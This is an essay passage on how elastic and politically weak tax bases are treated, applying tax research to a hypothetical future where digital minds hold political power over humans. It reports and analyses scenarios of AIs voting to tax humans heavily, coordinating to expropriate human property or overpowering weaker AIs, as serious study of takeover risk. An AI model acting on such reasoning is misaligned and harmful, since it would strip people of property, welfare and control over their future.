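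## What governments do when some taxpayers can leave

Human governments have decades of experience with taxpayers who can leave. As barriers to trade, investment and migration fell in the late twentieth century, firms and highly paid workers could move more easily, while most people stayed. If elasticity guides tax policy, governments should have responded by raising taxes on the people who stayed.

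### Income taxes as borders opened

In *The Taxing Deed of Globalization*, Egger, Nigai and Strecker (2019) found that greater openness to trade and migration in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, cut the tax burden of the top 1 per cent of earners by 0.59 to 1.45 percentage points between 1994 and 2007 and raised the burden of the middle class. Before 1994, openness had led the same governments to tax high earners progressively more.

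The middle-class rise is larger than it looks. The American Economic Association's *Earn less, pay more* (2019) puts it at 0.03 to 0.05 points for the median earner. In a 2016 draft of *The Taxing Deed of Globalization*, Egger and colleagues divide earners into hundredths and define each group's relative burden as its share of all the income tax and social security contributions that employees pay. For example, if the top hundredth pays 10 per cent of the total and the median hundredth pays 0.7 per cent, a 1-point fall in the top share means those earners pay a tenth less, while a 0.04-point rise in the median share means people there pay about 6 per cent more. Rises of that size in 25 groups would offset the entire fall at the top.

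The draft estimates that between 1994 and 2007 globalisation raised the tax rates of middle earners by about 1.5 percentage points and lowered the rate of the top 1 per cent by about the same amount.

To get these results, Egger and colleagues collected the income tax rules of 252 countries and territories. For the 65 largest economies, they estimated the wage of each hundredth of earners and calculated what a single man on that wage would owe. Because low taxes can themselves attract trade and workers, the researchers could not rely on a correlation between openness and taxes alone.

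Egger and colleagues addressed this by measuring the barriers between countries. Suppose country A buys 10 from country B for every 100 it buys at home, and B buys 20 from A for every 100 it buys at home. Multiplying the two ratios gives 0.02. If a new tax makes everything B produces more expensive, A's ratio might halve while B's doubles, and the product is still 0.02. If transport between the two countries gets cheaper, both ratios rise and so does the product. The measure therefore responds to falling barriers but not to the effect of taxes on production costs. They applied the same method to migration. It can't rule out that governments that opened their borders also cut top taxes for political reasons, although the estimates account for whether the left or the right controlled the legislature.

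The evidence that governments were afraid of emigration is weaker. Egger and colleagues find a clear fall in top taxes when they measure openness by trade, but their estimate is imprecise when they use migration. Trade also left the relative tax burden of the poorest fifth of workers unchanged after 1994, even though few of them could easily have moved abroad. Governments seem to have raised taxes on people who were unlikely to leave and had a reasonable amount of money to tax. In *The impact of globalisation on tax structures in OECD countries* (2016), a column on the draft, Egger and colleagues report no effect outside the OECD.

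American states are a cleaner case because people can move freely between them. From 2000 to 2007, states with more migration in and out had lower state income tax rates for the top 6 per cent of earners. When Egger and colleagues added the federal income tax, which people can't escape by moving to another state, more migration was clearly associated with lower combined rates only for the top 2 per cent.

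### Capital that became easier to tax

*Capital Taxation, Development, and Globalization* (Bachas, Fisher-Post and colleagues, 2024) compares taxes on labour and capital in 154 countries, with data back to 1965 for about half of them. Each rate is the tax governments collected on labour or capital divided by the income it earned. Worldwide, the rate on labour rose from 16 per cent in the mid-1960s to 25 per cent in the late 2010s, while the rate on capital fell from 32 to 26 per cent.

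The rise in labour taxes may not be a shift from taxing what can move to taxing what can't, though it looks like one. Labour taxes include social security contributions, and one theory holds that open economies raise these to insure workers against foreign competition. If so, workers are at least partly paying for their own insurance, rather than only replacing the tax lost on capital that left.

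The decline in capital taxation also happened only in rich countries, where the rate fell from 38 or 39 per cent to 32 or 33. In developing countries it rose from 10 per cent in 1989 to 18 per cent in 2018, while those countries were opening to trade. Brazil's rate went from 7 to 27 per cent and India's from 5 to 12. China accounts for a good part of the average increase, but without China the rate still rose from 10 to 15 per cent. The developing-country rate rose in all 54 versions of the series that Bachas and colleagues calculated.

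They attribute about a third of the increase to trade. In developing countries, trade helps large companies grow, and large companies keep accounts, employ many people and are hard to overlook. Small unregistered businesses pay little tax, whatever they legally owe. Between 1989 and 2018, the corporate sector's share of output in these countries grew from 53 to 62 per cent.

Trade also pushed governments to cut their official tax rates on companies, as the usual theory about mobile capital predicts. In an invented example, half of a country's capital income arises in companies that pay 20 per cent and half in small businesses that pay 4 per cent, so the average tax rate is 12 per cent. Trade then raises the companies' share to 70 per cent, and the government cuts their rate to 18 per cent to keep them from leaving. The average rate still rises to 13.8 per cent.

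How much a government can collect therefore depends on which economic activity it can observe as well as on which taxpayers can leave. Digital minds that worked for a few large hosts with complete records might be easier to tax than humans who grew vegetables and repaired each other's roofs. The studies that inspired the simple story looked at rich countries and assumed good records.

### How many people move

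*Taxation and Migration* (Kleven, Landais and colleagues, 2020) reviews about a dozen studies of whether people move because of income tax. Most measure an elasticity, the percentage change in the number of people living in a place when the share of income they keep after tax rises by 1 per cent. Researchers who separated newcomers from natives found very different elasticities for the two groups. The table also shows the tax rate that would raise the most revenue from each group if people could respond only by moving. That rate is 1/(1 + elasticity), the same formula as for a government that gives no weight to taxpayers' welfare.

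| People studied | Elasticity, newcomers | Revenue-maximising rate | Elasticity, natives | Revenue-maximising rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top inventors, eight rich countries | 1 | 50% | 0.03 | 97% |
| Top footballers, 14 European countries | 1 | 50% | 0.15 | 87% |
| Top 1% of earners, Denmark | 1.6 | 38% | 0.02 | 98% |
| Inventors, US states | 1.23 | 45% | 0.11 | 90% |

Part of the gap between foreigners' and natives' elasticities comes from the different sizes of the two groups. If a country has 1,000 highly paid foreigners and 100,000 highly paid natives, and a tax cut adds 100 people to each group, the number of foreigners rises by 10 per cent and the number of natives by 0.1 per cent. A low elasticity for natives therefore doesn't mean that they are more attached to the country than foreigners, though many probably are.

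The Danish estimate comes from a reform in the early 1990s. Foreigners who came to work in Denmark and earned above a threshold could pay a flat income tax of 30 per cent for up to three years, when the normal top rate was 68 per cent. Before the reform, the number of foreigners earning just above the threshold had moved in step with the number just below it. Afterwards, the number above more than doubled relative to the number below. In sport and entertainment, it rose more than fivefold.

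These are unusual people in a small country. Kleven and colleagues note that a small territory is easier to leave, and that the elasticity for the whole world would be zero, since nobody could leave. They also found no sign that countries with lower top tax rates had more high-earning foreigners. Luxembourg and Belgium attract far more of them than Romania or Poland despite higher taxes, so other factors matter more. Rodrigo Sauco (2025) reviews the literature in *Millionaires on the Run* and warns that the estimates vary too much to support any overall conclusion without considering each country's circumstances.

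Most people hardly migrate in response to taxes. Kalin, in *Migration and Tax Policy*, uses data on the entire working population of Finland, a high-tax country, and estimates an average migration elasticity of around 0.0005. Responses were larger among top earners but still small, at least up to the top thousandth. According to *Time*, researchers also found little migration among millionaires after New Jersey raised its top tax rates.

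Wealth taxes, which would matter more to humans living off their savings, lead some rich people to leave. Using Scandinavian records, Jakobsen, Kleven and colleagues found in *Taxing Top Wealth* (2024) that raising the top wealth tax rate by one percentage point reduces the number of wealthy taxpayers by about 2 per cent. If those who leave take 2 per cent of the taxed wealth with them, a government that doubles its rate from 1 to 2 per cent still collects 96 per cent more than before. Many who leave own businesses, which suffer as a result, but total employment falls by only 0.02 per cent and output by 0.1 per cent.

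However, taxpayers can move their money out of a country without leaving it themselves. Kleven and colleagues report estimates, based on leaked bank records, that the richest 0.01% of Scandinavians evade about a quarter of their tax by moving assets and investment income abroad.

Governments sometimes cut taxes because they overestimate how many taxpayers would leave. Many Swiss cantons cut or abolished their inheritance taxes because politicians feared that rich pensioners would move to cantons with lower taxes. The economists Marius Brülhart and Raphaël Parchet later found that these taxes had little effect on where pensioners lived.

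### Low taxes for foreigners

By 2020, at least eight European countries offered special income tax terms to people who moved there. Denmark had cut its rate for qualifying foreigners to 27 per cent and extended the scheme to seven years. Spain charged a flat 24 per cent for six years, Portugal charged a flat 20 per cent for ten, and Italy exempted half of a newcomer's taxable income for five years.

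These schemes are the closest thing in modern tax law to a discount for being mobile. A Danish engineer and a foreign one could do the same job for the same salary and owe very different amounts. Kleven and colleagues show that this can make sense for a government that cares only about its own residents. Such a government should charge foreigners the rate that raises the most revenue from them, or less if their skills benefit their coworkers. With an elasticity of 1.6, the revenue-maximising rate is 38 per cent, counting payroll and consumption taxes as well as income tax, so even Denmark's low rate for foreigners might have been too high.

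Newly arrived foreigners get their tax break because they could have stayed away, not because they have political power. Most of them cannot vote in national elections.

The same formula gives rates of 87 to 98 per cent for natives, and no government taxes its citizens at anything close to that. The formula leaves out that people would work less or hide income, which would make the revenue-maximising rate much lower. Natives also vote, and the government is supposed to care about them, so it has no reason to aim for maximum revenue.

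Competition between countries has not driven top tax rates to zero. The rates fell around the 1980s, then stayed fairly flat for two or three decades. In 2015, counting payroll and consumption taxes, the top rate was 75 per cent in Sweden and 48 per cent in the United States. Kleven and colleagues suggest that fear of retaliation may restrain governments. *Nonlinear Taxation and International Mobility in General Equilibrium* (2022) gives another reason, which is that governments gain less from cutting taxes on mobile high earners once the effect of migration on wages is counted.

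### Why governments tax land so lightly

Governments do not mainly tax whatever cannot move. Land would come first if they did, but yearly taxes on land and buildings together raise only about 1 per cent of national output in the average OECD country, or around 3 per cent of all tax revenue. The United States, Canada and Britain are near the top with roughly 3 per cent of output. In developing countries, Bachas and colleagues put property and wealth taxes combined at 0.3 per cent of net output in 1989, though these taxes have grown since.

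If half of the OECD's 1 per cent falls on land and half on buildings, and land earns 5 per cent of all income, the yearly tax would take 10 per cent of land rent. The worldwide average tax rate on labour is 25 per cent.

A 10 percent tax can work despite large valuation errors, though officials often blame the difficulty of valuation. Politics also makes valuations worse than they need to be. England still bases its council tax on 1991 home values, and western Germany used 1964 values until 2025, although both countries have plenty of surveyors and sales records. Governments put off revaluation because people whose bills go up notice at once.

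There are many such losers, because most households in most OECD countries own their home. Employers deduct income tax before workers see the money, whereas a property tax usually arrives as a bill. Some owners, especially pensioners, have a valuable house but little cash to pay the tax. Today's owners also bear the whole cost of a new land tax at once, while the benefits of a better tax system arrive slowly and go partly to people who are still children. Many owners feel cheated because they paid the full price for their home out of income that the state had already taxed. In 1978, Californian voters passed Proposition 13, which limits the basic property tax to 1 per cent of a home's assessed value and lets that value rise by no more than 2 per cent a year until someone buys the home.

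Few of these obstacles would protect a human minority under digital rule. Digital officials could value every plot daily, so difficulty of valuation would be a weak reason not to tax land. Humans would still be short of cash, notice the bill and take the loss on the day the tax was announced. But these problems restrain human governments mainly because the people affected can vote them out or because legislators sympathise with them. A government without either restraint could simply take a share of a pensioner's house if the pensioner lacked the cash to pay.

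Digital landowners might give humans some protection by accident. In the earlier example, digital minds own 90 of the 150 of land, so they would pay most of a uniform land tax and might organise against it. This protection could fail if a few digital minds owned all 90 and the other digital minds rented, because the landless majority could outvote digital and human owners together. It would also disappear if the law set higher rates for the districts where humans live.

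Human governments tax property more heavily when its owners cannot vote. Michigan charges a local school tax of up to $18 per $1,000 of taxable value on second homes but exempts main homes. Many owners of second homes vote elsewhere. Singapore charges most foreigners an extra duty of 60 per cent when they buy a home, but citizens pay no extra duty on their first. Both policies have other justifications, such as keeping houses affordable for residents. They still suggest that governments tax land lightly because its owners have political influence, since a second home is no easier to move than a first one.

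### Outsiders who cannot leave

Highly paid foreigners have little political power but can leave, while native workers mostly stay but can vote. Humans under digital rule could have neither protection, and modern tax data from democracies include few large groups in that position. Migration studies can be used to estimate how much the threat of leaving holds down a tax, and the history of property tax gives some evidence of how well votes do the same, but neither shows how high taxes go when people can't leave and have no vote.

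The elasticities don't transfer either. A Danish executive's reluctance to emigrate reflects language, friends, schools and the tax rates Denmark has charged. At a rate of 90 per cent, the elasticity might be quite different. The Danish footballers are also a poor stand-in for digital minds, since they had only a few hundred places to fill and each had to find a club.

A digital democracy would also have a different electorate. In the countries studied by Egger and colleagues and by Kleven and colleagues, the great majority of voters stay put, and they grant tax concessions to mobile outsiders because they want their money or skills. Many voters resent these concessions. In a digital democracy, the mobile taxpayers would be the voters, so lower taxes on mobile people would cut the voters' own taxes and be much less likely to meet resistance.

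Older history has more examples of people who could neither vote nor easily leave. Under the French salt tax mentioned earlier, the monarchy charged very different rates in different provinces. The tax was heavy around Paris, where the law also required households to buy a minimum amount of salt each year, so they could not avoid the tax by using less. Brittany had been in a position to bargain when it joined the kingdom, so it kept an exemption and paid almost nothing. Bretons needed salt as much as Parisians did, so elasticity cannot explain the difference.

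## What a digital majority would gain from taxing humans and what would restrain it

The French monarchy raised large sums from people who could neither vote nor easily leave. A digital legislature might get very little from humans in the same position, because humans could make up only a tiny part of the economy. In the first two-base example, humans and digital minds spent equal amounts. Suppose instead that humans spend 10 a year and digital minds spend 990, the elasticities are still 0.25 and 1, and the state needs to raise 99.

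| | Uniform tax | Inverse-elasticity rule |
|---|---|---|
| Tax rate on humans | 9.9% | 38.4% |
| Tax rate on digital minds | 9.9% | 9.6% |
| Tax paid by humans | 0.99 | 3.84 |
| Total excess burden | 4.864 | 4.758 |

The inverse-elasticity rule reduces total excess burden by about 0.11, a thousandth of the revenue, and nearly quadruples the tax humans pay. Counting both tax and excess burden, humans lose about 3.0, or 30 per cent of their previous spending, while digital minds gain about 3.1, or 0.3 per cent of their spending.

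The small-tax formula is inaccurate at a rate as high as 38 per cent. With straight-line demand, the rates that collect the full 99 are about 43 and 10.8 per cent. Compared with a uniform tax of 11.1 per cent, they save about 0.17, still less than two thousandths of the revenue.

The saving is small because humans have so little to tax, and a legislature that cared only about efficiency would have higher priorities. Each extra dollar from humans lets the state take a dollar less from digital minds, which spares them roughly 10 cents of excess burden. Even if human purchases did not respond to tax at all, a tax that doubled the price of everything humans bought would collect only 10 from them and save about 0.85.

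### How small the human share could become

Growiec and colleagues expect that once AI can do every essential task, almost all income will go to the owners of physical capital, including compute and robots. They expect wages to shrink towards zero as a share of income. The share going to AI software will also shrink towards zero, because its owners can copy it onto any available machine, which makes machines the scarce input. Humans who owned enough machines could still do well.

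In one scenario that Growiec and colleagues describe, autonomous AIs keep what they earn and buy their own machines, while a human economy continues alongside theirs. The human share of the economy gradually vanishes, even though the AIs respect human property throughout.

If human spending stayed at 10 while digital spending grew to 9,990, and the state needed 990, the rule would again save about 0.11, which would now be only a ten-thousandth of the revenue. The recommended tax rate on humans would hardly change, at about 39 per cent, so a legislature that looked only at the rates would not notice that the saving that justified them had become negligible relative to revenue.

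The efficiency gain would be largest early on. When the two groups spent equal amounts, the rule saved a little over 1 per cent of revenue. Digital minds that took power while humans still owned half the economy would therefore have a better argument for taxing humans than later digital minds would.

### What the majority gains for itself

Digital voters would have a much stronger motive to shift taxes onto humans than to make taxation efficient. Of the 3.1 they gain in the example, only about 0.11 comes from reducing waste, and the rest is what humans lose. A majority gains from any tax it does not pay, regardless of how elastic the tax base is.

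The table compares the efficient tax on humans with the tax that would raise the most money from them, which a purely self-interested majority would choose. The second column uses the small-tax formula, and the third assumes straight-line demand.

| Human elasticity | Rate under the inverse-elasticity rule | Rate that raises the most from humans |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 38% | 200% |
| 1 | 9.9% | 50% |
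| 4 | 2.5% | 12.5% |

At each elasticity, the self-interested rate is about five times the efficient rate. In the bottom row, humans are four times as responsive as digital minds, so the inverse-elasticity rule would tax them at a quarter of the digital rate, but a self-interested majority would still tax them more heavily than itself.

The same motive could divide digital minds. If the law can single out a minority, 60 per cent of digital minds could vote to tax the other 40 per cent. If spending were spread evenly among digital minds, that minority would spend 396 a year, about forty times as much as humans. Humans would be easy to tax but would yield relatively little revenue, so a legislature willing to exploit minorities would have larger targets among digital minds.

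### Voters who think they can avoid a tax

Real voters do not always choose the tax that costs them least. *An Inverse-Ramsey Tax Rule* (Micheletto, Moore and colleagues, 2025) shows how overconfidence can reverse the usual rule. In its model, everyone is identical and knows how she will respond to a tax. But each person expects others to respond less than she does, and so to keep buying the taxed good while she switches to something else.

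The tax that such a voter wants on each good satisfies

tax as a share of the taxed price × elasticity = 1 − v × (her purchases / average purchases)

The term v is the value to her of an extra dollar of income, relative to an extra dollar of revenue. The elasticity and the average purchases are her own estimates. If her beliefs are correct, she buys the same as everyone else, the ratio is one, and the right-hand side is the same for every good, which gives the inverse-elasticity rule. If she thinks others will buy more of the taxed good than she will, the ratio falls below one and she wants a higher tax, because she expects others to pay most of it. She also underestimates how much revenue the tax will lose.

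In the paper's main example, the true elasticities of two goods are 0.6 and 2.5. Voters know that the second good is more elastic, but they think other people's elasticity for it is only 1.375. Solving the paper's equations gives tax rates of about 27 per cent on the first good and 44 per cent on the second, whereas voters with correct beliefs would choose about 55 and 9 per cent. The mistaken rates raise less money than voters expect because everyone else cuts back too, but the more elastic good is still taxed at the higher rate after voters raise taxes to fill the gap.

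When taxes are small, the rates reverse if voters think the elasticity of the more responsive good is below the average of the two true elasticities. With elasticities of 0.25 and 1, voters would have to believe the second was below 0.625.

Micheletto and colleagues think overconfidence may help explain why people dislike taxes on estates, wealth and anything else that depends on past decisions, since nobody can hope to avoid them. The paper cites surveys by the economist Stefanie Stantcheva in which efficiency arguments played no role in Americans' views on income and estate taxes.

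Digital voters might not make this mistake. The evidence for it comes from psychology experiments in which people rate themselves above average, and Micheletto and colleagues leave measuring how people see their own ability to avoid taxes to later research. Hanson's uploads behave like the humans they came from, so they would probably be overconfident too. But a mind with a million copies can predict very well what those copies will do, so it would struggle to believe that it was better at avoiding tax than all of them.

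If digital voters were overconfident about avoiding taxes, humans would benefit only from their views on taxes that both groups pay. A digital voter might prefer a tax on computing, which she expects to avoid, to a land tax, which she cannot avoid. That preference would help human landowners. More accurate digital voters would recognize that the land tax is efficient, and humans would lose this accidental protection.

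Overconfidence would not stop a tax on human food. A digital voter buys no food, so the ratio in the formula is zero and the right-hand side is one, which is the condition for maximum revenue. Micheletto and colleagues note in a footnote that the same mathematics applies when the majority's tastes differ from everyone else's, even if nobody is mistaken. A self-interested majority would therefore not tax humans less if it were better informed.

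### Taxes that humans could not survive

A digital majority that wanted only money would stop at the tax rate that raises the most. If it also wanted the land and materials that humans use, it might set the rate higher. In a 2026 online discussion of AI and property rights, one commenter worried about AIs that believed in taxing land heavily, since the commenter's flat could hold several hundred racks of servers. AIs might even tax atoms directly, since the carbon in a human body earns them nothing.

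Another participant replied that people can benefit from growth without producing anything. Humans could hold index funds or gold, which would rise in value with the economy, and a land tax would ideally rise more slowly unless the land was especially scarce.

Much depends on how scarce land is. Suppose a human owns shares worth 1,000,000, which grow by 5 per cent a year after her living costs, and she owes 20,000 a year in land tax. If the tax also grows by 5 per cent a year, it stays at 2 per cent of her shares, and she can pay it for ever. If data centres compete for sites and the tax grows by 15 per cent a year, it reaches about 5 per cent of her shares within ten years, even ignoring the shares she has sold to pay it. After that, the tax takes more than the shares earn.

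Index funds could protect her from a tax that rises a little faster than expected, but not from legislators who want her gone, because they could tax the funds too. The commenter expected AIs indifferent to humans to vote for taxes on land, atoms or property high enough to drive humans to extinction.

To explain why, the commenter compared humans with retired people. The young could vote to kill everyone who has retired and share out their property. They don't because they hope to retire themselves, they care about their parents, and organising it would be hard. In the commenter's view, only the difficulty of organising might protect humans from AIs, and much smarter AIs would soon overcome it.

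The other participant answered that any group that voted to take another group's property would have to worry about someone later doing the same to it. Strong property rights can therefore last when nobody knows who will hold power next, provided that people dislike risk or gain a lot from investment, trade and specialisation. Before accepting this, the commenter wanted to know how much AIs would have to dislike risk, and how large those gains would have to be, for the argument to work.

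The disagreement is largely about whether digital voters would expect to be in the humans' position one day. In the first table, moving to the inverse-elasticity rule gains a digital voter 0.3 per cent of her spending and costs a human 30 per cent. A digital voter should therefore oppose the change if she thinks it adds more than about one percentage point to her own chance of being on the losing side of a similar law. If she dislikes risk, a slightly smaller increase is enough.

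This protection is strongest when humans own little. When both groups spent 100, digital minds gained 6.4 from the rule and humans lost 6.2, so even a digital voter certain to suffer the same loss later would come out slightly ahead.

### Who would expect to be next

Guive Assadi thinks AIs would protect human property in order to protect their own. He asks why the other American states do not seize the wealth of Alaska, which he puts at roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to allow it, and Alaska could not win a war against them. Assadi thinks they hold back mainly because a seizure would make property everywhere less secure. In his AXRP interview, he mentions that after the Bolsheviks confiscated most land and factories in Russia, industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent.

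The Russian example does not transfer easily to humans who produce nothing. The Bolsheviks took property from the farmers and factory owners the economy depended on, during a civil war that did much damage of its own. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, objects that AIs could take property only from those who do no useful work and leave everyone else's alone.

Assadi replies that useful AIs will not stay useful. He imagines three kinds of AI of increasing ability and expects the weakest to see what happens to humans and worry about becoming obsolete themselves. Once better models replace them, they too will have savings and nothing to contribute. If they help set a precedent that the useless can lose their property, they will eventually suffer from it.

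This argument requires that AI keeps improving in a way that leaves older minds behind. If owners could always upgrade old AIs, those AIs would have less to fear. Assadi asks why humans could not then be upgraded too, and Filan answers that engineers can design AIs to be easily upgraded, whereas human brains did not evolve for that. Assadi also suggests that AIs might want to retire and enjoy their wealth, though he doesn't rely on this. A company building an AI worker would not usually want it to look forward to retirement.

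The most capable AIs might feel safe whatever happened to everyone else. Filan supposes that they do 60 per cent of the work and weaker AIs do the other 40 per cent. Assadi thinks the weaker AIs might then strike or demand higher wages if humans lost their property. If the weaker AIs earn 40 per cent of the digital minds' 990, or 396, a pay rise of just over 2.5 per cent would cost their employers 10 a year, which is everything that humans spend. The strongest AIs could therefore lose money by frightening their workers, even if they felt safe themselves.

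Filan argues that the strongest AIs could take over the weaker ones' hardware and use it to run more copies of themselves, a temptation that conquering Alaska would not offer. Assadi answers that a threatened AI might destroy its data centre first, and that the economy might always need small, cheap AIs for simple work, so someone would have to build new ones anyway. Neither claims to know how easy it will be to protect computers from the AIs running on them.

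For fear of being next to protect humans, digital minds must also believe that what is done to humans could be done to them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Dos Capital* that if human wealth did not shrink fast enough, AIs would at some point probably coordinate to take it while continuing to respect each other's property. He says that this has often happened to groups that were rich but had little power. If he is right, humans would be most at risk after they had lost political power but before their share of the economy had become small. In the two-base examples, that is also when the majority has the most to gain.

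In a passage that the economist Bryan Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson suggested that humans might become the retirees of a society of uploads. He hoped the uploads would be reluctant to take human property if both groups relied on the same legal, financial and political systems and kept many social ties. For instance, a bank that holds both human and digital savings could not easily default on one group without worrying the other.

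Caplan objects that uploads live through millennia in one human year, so even a 0.5 per cent chance per generation that they expropriate humans would add up to about 40 per cent per human year. That implies roughly a hundred generations a year, each with the same chance. The chance might fall if every generation inherited a longer record of secure property. At 0.005 per cent per generation, the annual chance would be about 0.5 per cent. Hanson replied that he had offered only a "reasonable hope", and that he could say little about what would happen after the year or two he expected this era to last.

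These restraints would not help if one AI, or one tightly coordinated group, became far stronger than everyone else. Assadi accepts that it would then have nobody to fear and would not need an economy run by others. He puts the risk of a catastrophe such as human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5 to 10 per cent even if AIs have property rights, in large part because power could suddenly become concentrated in this way.

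### Why property rights may not stop a tax

Most of these arguments are about confiscation, but a tax can take almost as much while leaving property law intact. The other states don't confiscate Alaskans' property, but Alaskans still pay federal taxes at rates that Congress sets.

Salib and Goldstein (2026) want to give AIs rights that would let them make many small, mutually beneficial deals with humans. Each side would have a reason to keep the peace, because conflict would end the deals. Assadi notes that their proposal assumes AIs will want to buy human labour. Humans who had only land to offer could rent it out year after year, but their digital tenants could vote to tax the rent.

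A commenter on *Beyond Control*, an essay on the strategic case for AI rights, raised the same problem with the roles reversed. The commenter asked why humans wouldn't confiscate AIs' wealth if AIs became very rich while humans still made the laws. Another commenter replied that humans would eventually gain so much from trade with AIs that confiscation would be self-defeating. A digital majority would have the same reason not to confiscate human wealth only if humans still had something valuable to sell.

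Thomas Jefferson's policy towards Native Americans, which Assadi discusses on AXRP, was closer to a heavy tax than to total confiscation. Jefferson thought modern farming might need only a tenth of the land that hunting and traditional farming took. The government would teach tribes such as the Cherokee to farm this way, press them to give up most of their land in exchange, and recognise their right to the rest. Assadi thinks this was economically rational, though he does not call it just.

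Andrew Jackson later broke the government's agreements and took the Cherokees' remaining land. According to Assadi, this was a mistake even on selfish grounds, because tribes further west could no longer trust the United States and had more reason to fight. If he is right, the prospect of future negotiations gave the government a reason to keep its promises, but did not stop it from first demanding most of the land. Digital legislators could likewise respect human property in principle but tax most of it away, on the grounds that humans use it inefficiently.

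As with levies on savings, humans would be safer if the law required every tax to apply to all owners at the same rate, though a uniform land tax could still burden them most. The majority would keep that rule only if enough of its members expected to need it themselves.

### A state that does not need human taxpayers

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares future AIs and humans to American workers and retired people. An American who earns a six-figure salary gives roughly 20 per cent of it to the old. Few would do this voluntarily for a stranger, but paying is easier than becoming an outlaw or leaving the country. Patel thinks AIs would put up with similar taxes to support humans, though they might rebel or leave if the rate were 99 per cent.

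Patel is thinking of AIs that live under human laws. If digital minds made the laws, they could vote to abolish a tax that supported humans, so they would not need to rebel or move to escape it. American retirees also vote, and the workers who support them expect to retire themselves.

A commenter on Patel's essay argues that humans would have trouble keeping political power once they lost their economic power. The commenter can find few or no groups that managed this, and points to the European aristocracy as one that did not. For more than a century workers have earned a fairly steady share of national income, so governments have depended on ordinary people for their power. If that changes, the state may stop serving them. The commenter cites *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, which argues that states look after their citizens partly because they depend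 on them.

In the example, a human tax strike would be weak. Humans pay 1 per cent of the revenue under the uniform tax and nearly 4 per cent under the inverse-elasticity rule, so even a very heavy tax would not make the state depend on them. If they all refused to pay, the legislature could replace the money by raising the digital rate from 9.6 to 10 per cent.

Humans could also lose their property without any tax. *On Owning Galaxies* argues that a much more intelligent AI could persuade people to sign their property away in a legally binding contract. Humans might hire digital advisers who were legally required to act in their interest, but digital legislators would write that law and decide how strictly to enforce it.

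Protecting humans would cost little because they would be such a small part of the economy. In *Dos Capital*, Mowshowitz expects that in a very rich society a very small tax could support every living human in comfort. In the example, digital minds could raise the whole 99 themselves with a 10 per cent tax. If they also paid for everything that humans now buy, the rate would be 11 per cent. Mowshowitz calls such support charity once the recipients have no leverage, and digital voters could choose to stop providing it.
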